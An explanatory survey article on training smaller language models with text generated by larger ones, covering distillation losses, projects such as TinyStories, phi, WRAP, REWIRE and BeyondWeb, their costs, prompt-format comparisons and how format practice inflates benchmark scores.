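# Training Smaller Language Models on Text Written by Larger Ones: Quality, Diversity and Demographic Balance

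## What it means to train one language model on text written by another

Many language models now learn partly from text that other language models wrote. A developer has a large model produce stories, exercises, answers to questions or reworded web pages, then trains a second, usually smaller, model on the result. Researchers mostly call this text synthetic data. It sometimes replaces scarce human writing and sometimes improves on human writing that is plentiful but poor. The model that writes the text is the generator. "Teacher" is a broader term for any model whose output another model, the student, learns from, whether that output is text or a set of probabilities. Distillation means training a student to reproduce what its teacher does.

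### Tokens, parameters and the two stages of training

A language model is a function that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are whole words where the word is common and fragments where it is rare. In an example that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give, one common method cuts "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den" but leaves "beautiful" whole. The probability of a passage is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

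$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. The model's only output is a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A model can have anywhere from millions to over a trillion of them. Training adjusts them slightly, passage by passage, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Pretraining does this with general text, often trillions of tokens, and produces a model that can continue almost any passage but follows requests poorly. Fine-tuning continues the process on a much smaller set of text, chosen for a task or a style of answering. Developers use model-generated text in both stages.

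### Why not just use human text?

One reason is that human text is running short. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) write in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that the largest open collections already cover most of what a crawler can reach. Villalobos and colleagues (2024), whose projection van Duijn and colleagues reproduce, give 2028 as their median estimate for when the stock of public human text will be used up.

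Some kinds of text are also scarce on the web. Only 2.7% of web data is conversational, according to *BeyondWeb* (2025), although chatting is one of the main uses of a finished model. Many languages have little text online. A generator can turn an encyclopedia article into a dialogue or write in Bengali, though the quality of the Bengali depends on the generator.

Generating training examples with a language model can also be cheaper than paying human annotators. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) cites an early comparison on a simple task, sorting film-review sentences into positive and negative. Three thousand examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, cost about 14 dollars and took 46 minutes. The same number from human annotators cost between 221 and 300 dollars and took about 1,000 minutes. But the human labels were better: a classifier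 reached 88% accuracy with 3,000 of them and only 76% with 6,000 examples from GPT-3. Although the prices and the quality gap belong to an old model, they show that developers were giving up accuracy to save money and time.

Privacy is the least well-founded of the motives. A hospital that cannot release its patients' notes might release invented notes with similar medical content. This protects patients only if the generator does not repeat its training data, and van Duijn and colleagues warn that models can reproduce exact snippets of sensitive text. The usual remedy, differential privacy, puts a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change the output, but stricter limits make the text less useful.

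### Two ways to learn from a teacher

Write $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p_\theta$ for the student's, where $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters. In the first form of distillation the teacher writes a passage, sampling each token from $q$, and the student trains on it by minimising the cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}),\qquad x_t\sim q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})$$

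The loss is large when the student gives a low probability to the token the teacher wrote. Developers use the same loss with human text. Here the teacher affects the loss only by supplying the tokens.

The second form dispenses with the draw. At every position it compares the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary $V$:

$$L_{\text{prob}}(\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{v\in V}q(v\mid x_{<t})\log\frac{q(v\mid x_{<t})}{p_\theta(v\mid x_{<t})}$$

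The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero only when both distributions give every token the same probability.

To see the difference, suppose a text begins "In the morning she drank" and the vocabulary has only three words for the next position. The teacher samples one of them, "tea".

| | tea | coffee | petrol | Text loss on "tea" | Divergence from teacher |
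|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | | |
| Student A | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Student B | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 1.39 |

Student B gives petrol the probability that should go to coffee. The text loss is the same for Student B as for Student A, because it depends only on the probability of the word that came up. The divergence is different for the two students. Unlike a single sampled word, the teacher's probabilities include its ranking of the words that were not sampled.

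With enough samples, the text would convey this too. Averaged over many draws, the text loss equals the divergence plus the teacher's entropy, a constant that is 0.72 here. Student A would average 0.72 and Student B 2.11, which gives the same gap of 1.39. But a long passage hardly ever recurs word for word, so the student usually gets one draw for each context. Even in a hundred draws, there is more than a one-in-three chance that "petrol" never appears. Rare tokens are the first to go missing from sampled text, which is how model collapse begins. In model collapse, models trained in succession on earlier models' output lose rare content.

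Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, showed how much the extra information can be worth. Their illustration is a picture of a BMW, which a good network will very seldom take for a garbage truck, but still far more often than for a carrot. Such probabilities are so small that they barely affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues flattened the distribution first. A network computes a raw score $z_i$ for each option and turns the scores into probabilities:

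$$q_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Raising it to 2 in the example above increases the probability of petrol from 0.01 to about 0.07. The student trains at the same temperature and returns to 1 afterwards.

Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. It made 146 test errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it also had to match the softened probabilities of a large network, which itself made 67. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected a single bias term, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits carried enough information about what a 3 looks like.

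Training on the teacher's text can help even when the teacher's probabilities are available. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) reports that students trained on a weighted sum of the two losses did better than students trained on the probability loss alone, across several model families and on both reasoning and coding tests. The students trained on the sum matched the teacher less closely on the teacher's own text, but they did better when continuing their own text, where an early mistake affects everything after it. The paper suggests that at some points only one token is right, such as the plus sign in a derivation, and training on a sampled token pushes the student to commit to it. At other points many tokens would work, and training on the full distribution helps the student keep those alternatives.

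Developers often have to train on text because many commercial services do not expose the scores that the second loss needs, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) notes. The scores also take up far more space than text. With the vocabulary that Niklaus and colleagues use, each position has 128,256 probabilities, whereas the text has one token. Text also works with any student, and people can read it, filter it and mix it with human writing.

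### From softened probabilities to whole corpora

Hinton and colleagues credited Rich Caruana's group with an earlier version of distillation, and ran their own experiments on images and speech. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied the method to machine translation. Matching the teacher on whole sentences was impractical because it means summing over every possible sentence, so they had the teacher translate the training set, kept the best translation that a search could find for each sentence, and trained the student on those with the ordinary loss. This was a crude substitute, since for German and English one such translation accounted for about 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Yet from English to German it worked better than matching the teacher word by word, and the best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality.

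In translation, people still supplied the sentences to translate. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write most of the inputs as well. They wrote 175 example tasks by hand and showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time, prompting it to produce new instructions and then inputs and answers to go with them. They kept a new instruction only if its wording did not overlap too heavily with one already in the pool. This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked instances. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on its own output. On 119 unfamiliar tasks, its score for overlap with reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that had learned from human annotators, scored 40.8. GPT-3 improved this much even though only 54% of the 200 instances that one team member checked were valid in every part. Before fine-tuning, it had tended to ramble and not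 stop, so much of the gain probably came from learning what an answer looks like, which it could learn even from wrong answers in the right form.

The TinyStories and phi projects soon extended the use of generated text to pretraining, and by 2026 the practice was routine. Niklaus and colleagues call generated text a standard component of training, and *Autodata* (2026) describes it as a central ingredient of the stages after pretraining. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data firm DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for Arcee's model Trinity Large. These included about 6.5 trillion tokens of reworked web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 800 billion of code. The model was trained on 17 trillion tokens in total, drawn from a mix of 20 trillion.

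*It's All Training* (2026) goes further and presents SYNTH, an open corpus made entirely of generated text and meant to cover all of a model's training in a single stage. It is unclear whether such text can replace human text. When Niklaus and colleagues trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on each of eight corpora, SYNTH gave a lower average score than three of the four collections of human web text.

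### Correct, varied and balanced

A student model trained on generated text learns only from that text. The text loss treats every token the same way, whether the sentence is true or false, new or repeated from a template, about a woman or a man. Anyone who wants the generated dataset to be accurate, varied or demographically balanced therefore has to make it so before training starts.

Correctness means that the statements are true and the answers right. Diversity is how widely the training set ranges over the topics, styles and wordings it should cover. Demographic balance means that groups of people appear in the same proportions as in a chosen reference distribution, which might be a national population, the membership of a profession, or a target such as equal shares.

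A training set can have any two of quality, diversity and demographic balance and lack the third. For example, a developer might want a hundred arithmetic word problems, each with a worked answer and one named person, and want half of those people to be women. One set could have only correct answers and cover topics as varied as recipes, train journeys and wages, but have men in ninety of the problems. A second could have only correct answers and equal numbers of women and men, but every problem is about someone who has three apples and buys two more. A third could be as varied as the first and as balanced as the second, but have thirty wrong answers. A developer who checked for only one of these faults would accept two of the three sets.

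A developer also can't fix these faults one at a time, because fixing one can worsen another. Van Duijn and colleagues report that pushing a generator towards less probable tokens makes its text more varied but less accurate. They describe a similar conflict in cleaning human text, where automatic filters meant to improve quality by removing toxic language can also remove legitimate writing in African American English, and so change whose writing appears in the data.

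## How the text is produced: written from a prompt or rewritten from existing documents

Developers can have a generator write training text from a prompt or rewrite existing documents. When writing from a prompt, the generator receives only a topic or an instruction and takes its facts from what it learned in training. When rewriting, it receives a document, usually a web page, that supplies the facts, and turns it into another form, such as an encyclopedia entry or a set of questions and answers. A small, cheap model can often rewrite a page about photosynthesis, because the task is mainly reading and paraphrasing, but writing a chapter on the subject from a prompt requires a model that learned it in training.

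### Writing from a prompt

Simply asking a large model for a million stories and training on the results works badly. *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) explains that the stories are very repetitive, even at a high sampling temperature.

Eldan and Li wanted to know how small a model could be and still write coherent English, so they needed many different stories in very simple language, which they got by changing the prompt every time. They collected about 1,500 words that a child of three or four would know and sorted them into nouns, verbs and adjectives. For each story, they drew one word of each type at random, along with a random selection of features such as a dialogue, a plot twist or a bad ending. They then asked GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to write a short story that used all of them.

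One prompt asked for a story with the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", a dialogue and a bad ending. GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl called Lily who decorates her room in an ancient house until a thunderstorm brings the roof down on her decorations. If the word list splits evenly into 500 verbs, 500 nouns and 500 adjectives, the words alone allow 125 million combinations, so two prompts will hardly ever be the same.

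Models with fewer than 10 million parameters learned to write fluent stories of several paragraphs from this text, usually after less than a day of training on a single GPU. Eldan and Li compared a 28-million-parameter student with GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model about fifty times its size. Both models continued a story in which Jane tastes Tom's soup and makes a face. In the student's version, the soup was bitter, and Tom apologised and found her some bread and cheese. In GPT-2 XL's version, Tom scowled and said that soup must be "fresh like your daughter". The smallest students still made logical mistakes. In a story where Lily's mother refuses her a dog, a 2.5-million-parameter model had Lily ask her mother for a dog, while a 33-million-parameter model had her ask her father for a cat.

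The comparison favors the student models, because GPT-2 XL was trained on web text, not children's stories. GPT-4, which had helped write the training text, also did the grading. Still, the experiment shows that a tiny model can write well if its range of subjects is narrow enough.

Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, tried the same approach on Python programming. They used GPT-3.5 to write just under a billion tokens of textbook material and about 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions. To limit repetition, they varied the topic and intended audience of the textbooks and the function names in the exercises. They added 6 billion tokens of human-written code that a classifier had selected as educational. The student model, phi-1, had 1.3 billion parameters and solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of short Python functions. They list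 GPT-3.5's score as 47%.

In Gunasekar and colleagues' intermediate results, a smaller, 350-million-parameter model solved 12.2% of the HumanEval problems after training on unfiltered human code, 17.7% after training on the filtered code, and 20.1% once the generated textbooks were added. The textbooks therefore helped less than the filtering did. The largest gain came at the end, when fine-tuning on the exercises raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 29% to 50.6%. Each exercise, like each HumanEval problem, describes a function for the model to complete. Gunasekar and colleagues checked the exercises for problems too similar to the test's, but the model had still practised the test's format.

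Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) moved on to common sense and general knowledge with the next model, phi-1.5, described in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*. They chose 20,000 topics, put samples of web text into the prompts for variety, and generated about 20 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained a model of the same design on 95 billion tokens of filtered web text and code. Phi-1.5 did far better than the comparison model on some tests and no better on others. On WinoGrande, where the model works out what a pronoun refers to, phi-1.5 scored 73.4% and the comparison model 60.4%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending for a description of an everyday scene, the scores were 47.6% and 47.8%.

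Outsiders could not find out why it worked, because Microsoft did not disclose some details of how it generated the text. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the gains might come from better writing or just from choosing topics close to those in the tests.

Cosmopedia, which Hugging Face released in 2024, is the open counterpart to the phi data. Hugging Face generated the text with Mixtral-8x7B, a model that anyone can download, using seed topics partly from curated sources such as Khan Academy and partly from the web. Cosmopedia contains more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories, but its second version has only about 27 billion tokens, so anyone who needs more has to repeat the data.

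Later prompts for textbook text contain more and more instructions. A template in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (2024) has slots for a topic, subtopics, keywords and a list of possible readers, from which the generator picks the most suitable. The generator must then write three to five passages of increasing difficulty, with a multiple-choice question at the end. The textbooks in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) start from keywords drawn at random from a web crawl, so nobody has to compile a list of topics. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) reports that organising generated textbooks at the level of the whole book makes them better training data. The effect appeared in two model settings, but each condition had only one training run, so some of it could be chance.

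### Rewriting existing documents

Maini and colleagues proposed rewriting to avoid both the cost of large generators and the gaps in their knowledge. Their method, WRAP, starts from C4, a large and messy collection of web text. They cut the text into passages of at most 300 tokens, because paraphrases of longer ones tended to lose information. Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, then paraphrased the passages in one of four styles: simple enough for a toddler, similar to Wikipedia, terse and difficult, or conversational, with questions and answers. The student models trained on equal parts originals and paraphrases, so that they would also learn to handle typos and clumsy sentences.

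A 1.3-billion-parameter student trained on both C4 and paraphrases of it averaged 49.4% on eight tests of general understanding. Students trained only on C4 averaged about 47.4%, even with twice as much of it. Students did much worse when Maini and colleagues made the variants by swapping in synonyms or deleting random words instead of paraphrasing, so having several versions of each text does not by itself explain the gain.

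Maini and colleagues concluded that paraphrases speed up learning but add no new knowledge, though one of their results suggests that they add a little. The largest improvement was on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where a model trained only on paraphrases scored 44.0% and one trained on all of C4 scored 33.5%. They suggest that Mistral corrected the misconceptions while paraphrasing, which would mean that some of the facts the model learned came from Mistral rather than the original text.

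NVIDIA rewrote far more text for Nemotron-CC, about two trillion tokens. It used one prompt to paraphrase weaker pages in the style of Wikipedia, and others to turn better pages into condensed versions, lists of facts, textbook-like passages or sets of up to eight questions with answers. The question prompt specifies a mixture of forms, including yes-or-no, multiple-choice and comparison questions.

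*Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents REWIRE, a method for rewriting web pages that quality filters normally discard. The prompt presents each page as a rough draft. Llama-3.3-70B works out the text's purpose and plans how an expert would improve it before writing the new version. A classifier then keeps the best tenth of the results.

The generator mostly paraphrases pages that have enough content. When a page is very short, or is something like a product listing, the generator makes up much of the content, and rewriting becomes writing from a prompt. Nguyen and colleagues accept that this increases the risk of false statements. *RePro* (2025) is more cautious and trains a model to recycle web pages faithfully. It also describes ProX, in which a 0.3-billion-parameter model learns to clean up each page with small edits instead of rewriting it freely.

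Two later projects compare many kinds of rewriting. *BeyondWeb* combines changes of format, tone and structure, and tests separately what each of several factors contributes. The paper comes from DatologyAI, which sells data curation, and describes the platform that produced the text as the company's product. Niklaus and colleagues tested twelve prompts under the same conditions and used the four they had designed themselves to build an open dataset, FinePhrase. Those four ask for a mathematics problem, a table, a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) or a tutorial.

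### One paragraph in three formats

Suppose a web page contains this invented paragraph:

> Our bakery opened in 1962. We bake 240 loaves every weekday and 360 on Saturdays, and we close on Sundays. A white loaf needs three hours to rise. Our rye needs eighteen, so please order it the day before.

The FAQ prompt asks the generator to extract or infer what a reader would want to know, and to make the result readable without the original:

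> **When is the bakery open?** It is open Monday to Saturday.
>
> **How many loaves does it bake?** It bakes 240 on each weekday and 360 on Saturday.
>
> **Why do customers have to order rye bread in advance?** Rye dough needs eighteen hours to rise, compared with three for white.

The table prompt asks for the main data and one question about them:

> | Day | Loaves baked |
> |---|---|
> | Each weekday | 240 |
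> | Saturday | 360 |
> | Sunday | None (closed) |
>
> **On which day does the bakery bake the most bread?** It bakes the most on Saturday, when it bakes 360 loaves.

The mathematics prompt asks for a problem with several steps and a worked solution:

> A bakery bakes 240 loaves on each of five weekdays and 360 on Saturday. How many loaves does it bake in a week?
>
> The bakery bakes 5 × 240 = 1,200 loaves on weekdays, so it bakes 1,200 + 360 = 1,560 loaves in a week.

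The mathematics problem leaves out the founding date and the rye, but it includes the weekly total, which the page only implies, and the steps for calculating it. A student model trained on the original page has to infer the total without those steps.

Generated text can miss the requested format or be inconsistent. Niklaus and colleagues show several outputs their generator produced from a page about the architect Paul Revere Williams. The mathematics prompt produced a question about who Williams was, with no arithmetic. The FAQ has headings and bullet points but no questions. The table lists seven celebrity clients, but the answer below it lists eight.

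### What it costs

For a small model, generating the text can take more computing time than training on it. Maini and colleagues needed about 25,000 GPU-hours to paraphrase 85 billion tokens. They estimate that training a 1.3-billion-parameter model takes about 6,000 GPU-hours, though at the training speed they quote it would take closer to 11,000. They estimate 30,000 for a 13-billion-parameter model, and at that size faster learning could save as much computing time in a single run as the paraphrasing took. Developers can also reuse the text for other models and generate it on idle processors.

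Costs have since come down a long way. Niklaus and colleagues collected these figures, all for the same type of processor:

| Dataset | Method | Generator | Tokens | GPU-hours | Tokens per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | Written from a prompt | Mixtral-8x7B | 25 billion | over 10,000 | under 2.5 million |
| REWIRE | Rewritten | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | about 352,000 | about 1.1 million |
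| FinePhrase | Rewritten | SmolLM2 1.7B | 486 billion | about 14,700 | about 33 million |

FinePhrase is larger than REWIRE and took about one twenty-fourth of the computing time. Most of the saving comes from using a generator with 1.7 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. For most prompts, the smaller generator did not make the student model perform worse. The figures for the other datasets are self-reported, so the comparison is approximate.

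### Which prompts work best

Niklaus and colleagues compared prompts while holding everything else fixed. They trained each student model, which had 1.2 billion parameters, on about 21 billion tokens, half of them original web text and half rewritten by the same one-billion-parameter generator, Gemma 3 1B. Both halves came from FineWeb-HQ, a set of web pages that a classifier had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for educational value. They then tested each student on twelve benchmarks in six categories. They mainly compared the results with those of a student trained only on DCLM, the strongest of the human-written web collections they tried.

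The scores below are useful only for ranking one training set against another. They are not percentages of correct answers. Every student scored under 5 on WinoGrande, for example, although guessing alone gets half of its two-way questions right. ARC consists of school science questions, SQuAD v2 of questions about a passage given to the model, and PIQA of questions about how to do everyday physical tasks.

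| Training text | Average | ARC | SQuAD v2 | HellaSwag | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Web text only** | | | | | |
| DCLM | 13.77 | 15.26 | 42.56 | 9.25 | 7.42 |
| FineWeb-HQ | 11.82 | 17.31 | 34.54 | 7.51 | 5.73 |
| **Half FineWeb-HQ, half rewritten with a new prompt** | | | | | |
| Mathematics problem | 15.31 | 20.73 | 53.81 | 7.68 | 6.11 |
| Table | 14.83 | 22.76 | 47.37 | 7.38 | 5.94 |
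| FAQ | 14.45 | 21.57 | 50.20 | 7.70 | 6.09 |
| Tutorial | 14.30 | 21.34 | 45.49 | 7.71 | 6.07 |
| **Half FineWeb-HQ, half rewritten with an older prompt** | | | | | |
| Varied questions (Nemotron-CC) | 14.58 | 21.56 | 51.65 | 7.51 | 5.86 |
| Continuation (BeyondWeb) | 13.73 | 20.49 | 43.27 | 7.52 | 6.08 |
| Guided rewrite (REWIRE) | 13.72 | 19.63 | 44.95 | 7.44 | 5.69 |
| Condensed version (Nemotron-CC) | 13.17 | 20.28 | 39.65 | 7.53 | 6.20 |
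| Wikipedia style (Nemotron-CC) | 13.14 | 19.46 | 42.90 | 7.40 | 5.90 |
| List of facts (Nemotron-CC) | 13.11 | 19.96 | 39.91 | 7.32 | 6.03 |
| Summary (BeyondWeb) | 13.01 | 19.51 | 39.55 | 7.18 | 5.57 |
| Textbook-like passage (Nemotron-CC) | 11.81 | 17.52 | 34.45 | 6.97 | 5.60 |

All four new formats beat DCLM, and seven of the eight older prompts scored below it. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that most rewriting offers little beyond what well-chosen web text already provides. But two of the seven lower-scoring prompts effectively tied with DCLM. They trailed it by 0.05 points or less, and scores typically moved by 0.2 to 0.5 points when the researchers repeated some runs with different random seeds.

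DCLM is also a demanding standard for these students because none of them were trained on it. Their source text was FineWeb-HQ, and a student trained only on FineWeb-HQ scored 11.82. Rewriting with every prompt but one improved on that score, and even plain summaries added more than a point. Only rewrites in a good format did better than DCLM, the best web text available.

Niklaus and colleagues then switched the generator to SmolLM2 1.7B, which wrote less uniform text. The table format's average rose to 17.18, from 14.83 in the table above.

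### Rewriting poor pages

Nguyen and colleagues note that quality filters can remove up to 99% of what a crawler collects, so recovering some of it would be valuable. In their main experiments, they assume that developers have run short of good text and must train on the same pages up to four times. They compared this repetition with adding an equal amount of rewritten text, about 82% of which came from pages the filter had rejected.

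The rewritten text raised the average score on 22 tasks from 28.9 to 29.9 for a 1-billion-parameter student and from 42.0 to 44.5 for a 7-billion-parameter student, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. Starting from twice as much web text and filtering it just as strictly gave scores of 29.4 and 42.5, so the rewritten pages helped at least as much as additional high-quality web pages. At 3 billion parameters, the gain was only 0.2 points, but it rose to 1.3 when Nguyen and colleagues reduced the share of rewritten text to 40%.

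Could the variety of the extra pages account for this, with no need for rewriting? Apparently not. When Nguyen and colleagues relaxed the filter and let in more pages as they were, the 1-billion-parameter student's score fell to 28.2. The *BeyondWeb* team made the comparison more directly, always keeping half of the training text as good web pages:

| Other half of the training text | Average accuracy |
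|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages, as they were | 45.6% |
| Ordinary web pages, rewritten | 48.6% |
| The same good pages again, rewritten | 49.2% |

Rewriting the ordinary pages raised the student model's score by three points. Rewriting good pages raised it slightly more, even though the model trained on the same content twice.

Niklaus and colleagues found the same order with their tutorial prompt. Replacing half of the FineWeb-HQ text with tutorials made from poor pages (those rated 0 or 1) raised the score from 11.82 to 12.99, and using tutorials made from good pages raised it to 14.30. When both the original text and the tutorials came from poor pages, the score was only 9.63. A developer who has good and poor pages but the budget to rewrite only one set should probably rewrite the good ones, because tutorials made from good pages and mixed with untouched poor pages scored 13.61, compared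 with 12.99 for the reverse.

Nguyen and colleagues think poor pages are useful because many contain worthwhile information that is too disorganised or too brief to learn from. A generator can put it in order and fill in what is missing. They found almost no relation between a page's quality score and the score of its rewritten version (a rank correlation of 0.18). Because the generator adds information, some of what the student learns from a rewritten page was not in the original.

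### The losses on HellaSwag and PIQA

Niklaus and colleagues found that all the mixtures they compared did worse than DCLM on HellaSwag and PIQA, the two tests about everyday situations. They attribute this to the generated text, which is less varied than ordinary writing. That explains part of the gap, since students trained only on generated text did worse still. With tables alone, the HellaSwag score fell from 7.38 to 6.05.

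But the table above suggests that the weakness came from how the source pages were selected, since it was there before any rewriting. Training on FineWeb-HQ alone gave scores of 7.51 on HellaSwag and 5.73 on PIQA, about the same as the mixtures. Pages that a classifier picks for educational value presumably contain little about everyday tasks such as cooking or mending a bicycle. Training on the pages that the classifier rated lowest gave a score of 8.95 on HellaSwag, though the results were poor on almost everything else.

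When Niklaus and colleagues made tutorials from DCLM pages and mixed them with DCLM, the loss in everyday common sense almost disappeared. The student scored 9.16 on HellaSwag and 7.50 on PIQA, compared with 9.25 and 7.42 for DCLM alone. A developer who wants to preserve common sense should therefore check the choice of web pages before blaming the rewriting.

### Why does rewriting help?

One possible benefit of rewriting is that it fits more information into fewer words. *BeyondWeb* tested this by having an 8-billion-parameter model summarise web pages, using a prompt that asked only for a summary. It then trained 1-billion-parameter student models on 20 billion tokens, half of them high-quality web text. Average accuracy was 46.7% when the other half was summaries, 47.1% when it was Cosmopedia, and 45.5% when it was the same web text repeated.

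Crudely condensing existing pages worked nearly as well as Cosmopedia, the textbooks and stories that a much larger model had written from chosen topics. This suggests that much of Cosmopedia's benefit comes from its information density rather than from the larger model's knowledge. The full BeyondWeb recipe reached 50.4%, so density can't be the whole explanation.

Cosmopedia looks much worse in Niklaus and colleagues' results, where it scores 10.33 on their scale, well below DCLM. This is most likely because they trained their student only on Cosmopedia, while the *BeyondWeb* students also trained on web text. When Niklaus and colleagues rewrote Cosmopedia as tutorials and mixed them with FineWeb-HQ, the score was 13.88.

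*BeyondWeb* also tested whether generated text can replace human text that a developer does not have. A student trained for two passes on only the second halves of web paragraphs scored 45.5%. Another, trained for one pass on the same halves plus continuations written by an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 46.2%, the same as a third trained on the full original paragraphs. Because the generator was continuing second halves, it could not simply recite an ending it had seen in its own training.

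Simple continuations appeared to be as good as fresh web text. However, the paper acknowledges that the generator had learned from far more than 20 billion tokens and may have put some of that knowledge into its continuations. If so, the student was indirectly learning from new human text. Fresh web text also beat plain repetition by only 0.7 points, which makes it hard to tell a good substitute from a mediocre one.

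DatologyAI sells BeyondWeb, the recipe that did best in all these tests, and has not released the text. In the paper's largest comparison, 8-billion-parameter students reached 63.7% with BeyondWeb, 61.1% with part of Nemotron-CC and 58.4% with WRAP-style questions and answers. Some of BeyondWeb's lead over WRAP may come from better source pages, because BeyondWeb started from a high-quality selection of DCLM pages, while the WRAP version started from RedPajama, a web collection with little filtering.

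### Better data, or practice for the test?

Most of these tests consist of questions, and the formats that did best also contain questions, so a student model might score higher either because it learned more or because it got used to the question format.

The SQuAD v2 scores roughly indicate the size of the second effect. SQuAD v2 makes up one twelfth of Niklaus and colleagues' average, and the mathematics format beat DCLM on it by 11.25 points. That accounts for about 0.94 points, or some 60%, of the format's 1.54-point lead in the average. SQuAD v2 accounts for nearly the whole lead of the FAQ format and of Nemotron-CC's varied questions. Formats without questions gained far less on it, and summaries and condensed versions scored below DCLM, so the questions evidently trained the student model to find answers in a text.

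Nguyen and colleagues saw something similar with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. At 3 billion parameters, training on Nemotron-CC's questions raised the MMLU score from 25.1%, which is no better than guessing, to 38.0%. The average over 22 other tasks rose only from 36.2 to 36.3. They suspect that the MMLU score rose because the training questions have a similar format to the test. A model that scores at chance may have learned some of the answers but not how to give them in that format.

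The explanation fails for ARC, because nearly every kind of rewriting raised the ARC score by two points or more over FineWeb-HQ alone. This includes continuations and condensed versions, which contain no questions unless the original page did. The models seem to have learned the material better. Leaked test questions did not cause the gains. Niklaus and colleagues searched for ten-word overlaps with the tests and found slightly fewer in the rewritten text than in the original pages.

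*BeyondWeb* tested a change in the style of the training text without generating any new text. It raised the share of naturally conversational web pages, such as forums and interview transcripts, from under 4% to 50%. Accuracy rose from 43.2% to 44.1%, with almost all of the gain achieved by the time the share reached 20%. Rewriting produced much larger gains in the paper's other experiments. But this experiment probably understates the benefit of closely matching the style of exam questions, because a forum thread resembles an exam question far less than a generated question with its answer does.

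Perplexity avoids the problem, because it involves no questions. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, and a lower value means that the model predicts a text better:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Maini and colleagues tested students on 21 kinds of mostly human text, from scientific papers to computer code. Students trained on both C4 and paraphrases predicted these texts better than students trained only on C4. The paper gives the average improvement as more than 10% in one place and about 50% in another, so its size is unclear. Still, practice at answering questions cannot easily explain the improvement.

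Rewriting therefore improves the data, and question formats raise scores further by making the model familiar with questions. That familiarity has some real value, since people mostly use these models by asking them questions. Its effect on scores matters most when a developer is choosing between formats. The FAQ prompt's average score is 0.68 points higher than DCLM's, but the two are about level when SQuAD v2 is excluded.

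## Mixing generated text with human text, and what repeated training on it does

Maini and colleagues trained their student models on equal parts web text and paraphrases, and many later experiments kept that ratio without testing another. In the two largest studies of the mixing ratio, the share of training tokens that is generated, one found that the best value was about 30% for rewritten text and the other found that it was 60 to 80%. Both found that a mixture works better than generated text alone.

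A slower danger is model collapse, in which small losses add up over many rounds of training.

### A thousand models and a fitted curve

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. Their human text was unfiltered web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive. Mistral-7B produced the generated text, which consisted of pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia, pages rewritten as questions and answers, and textbooks. For each textbook, Mistral drafted a ten-chapter outline from a web page, then wrote each chapter from the outline alone. One outline, for a textbook on the Baltimore Orioles' spring training, mistakenly lists a baseball league as one of the team's two fields.

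They measured each student's loss on 14 kinds of English text, including novels, patents and film subtitles, and on a set of Wikipedia articles. For a model of fixed size, they described the loss with a curve:

$$L(D)=\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

$D$ is the number of training tokens and $L(D)$ is the predicted loss. $E$ is the loss that would remain after training on unlimited text of the same kind. The fraction is the part of the loss that more text can remove. $B$ sets its size and $\beta$ sets how fast it shrinks as $D$ grows. If $\beta$ were 0.3, each doubling of the text would reduce this part by 19%. Kang and colleagues fitted $E$, $B$ and $\beta$ separately for each mixture, using runs of up to 100 billion tokens on 1-billion-parameter models. The fitted curves predicted the losses at 200 billion tokens with an average error of 0.41%.

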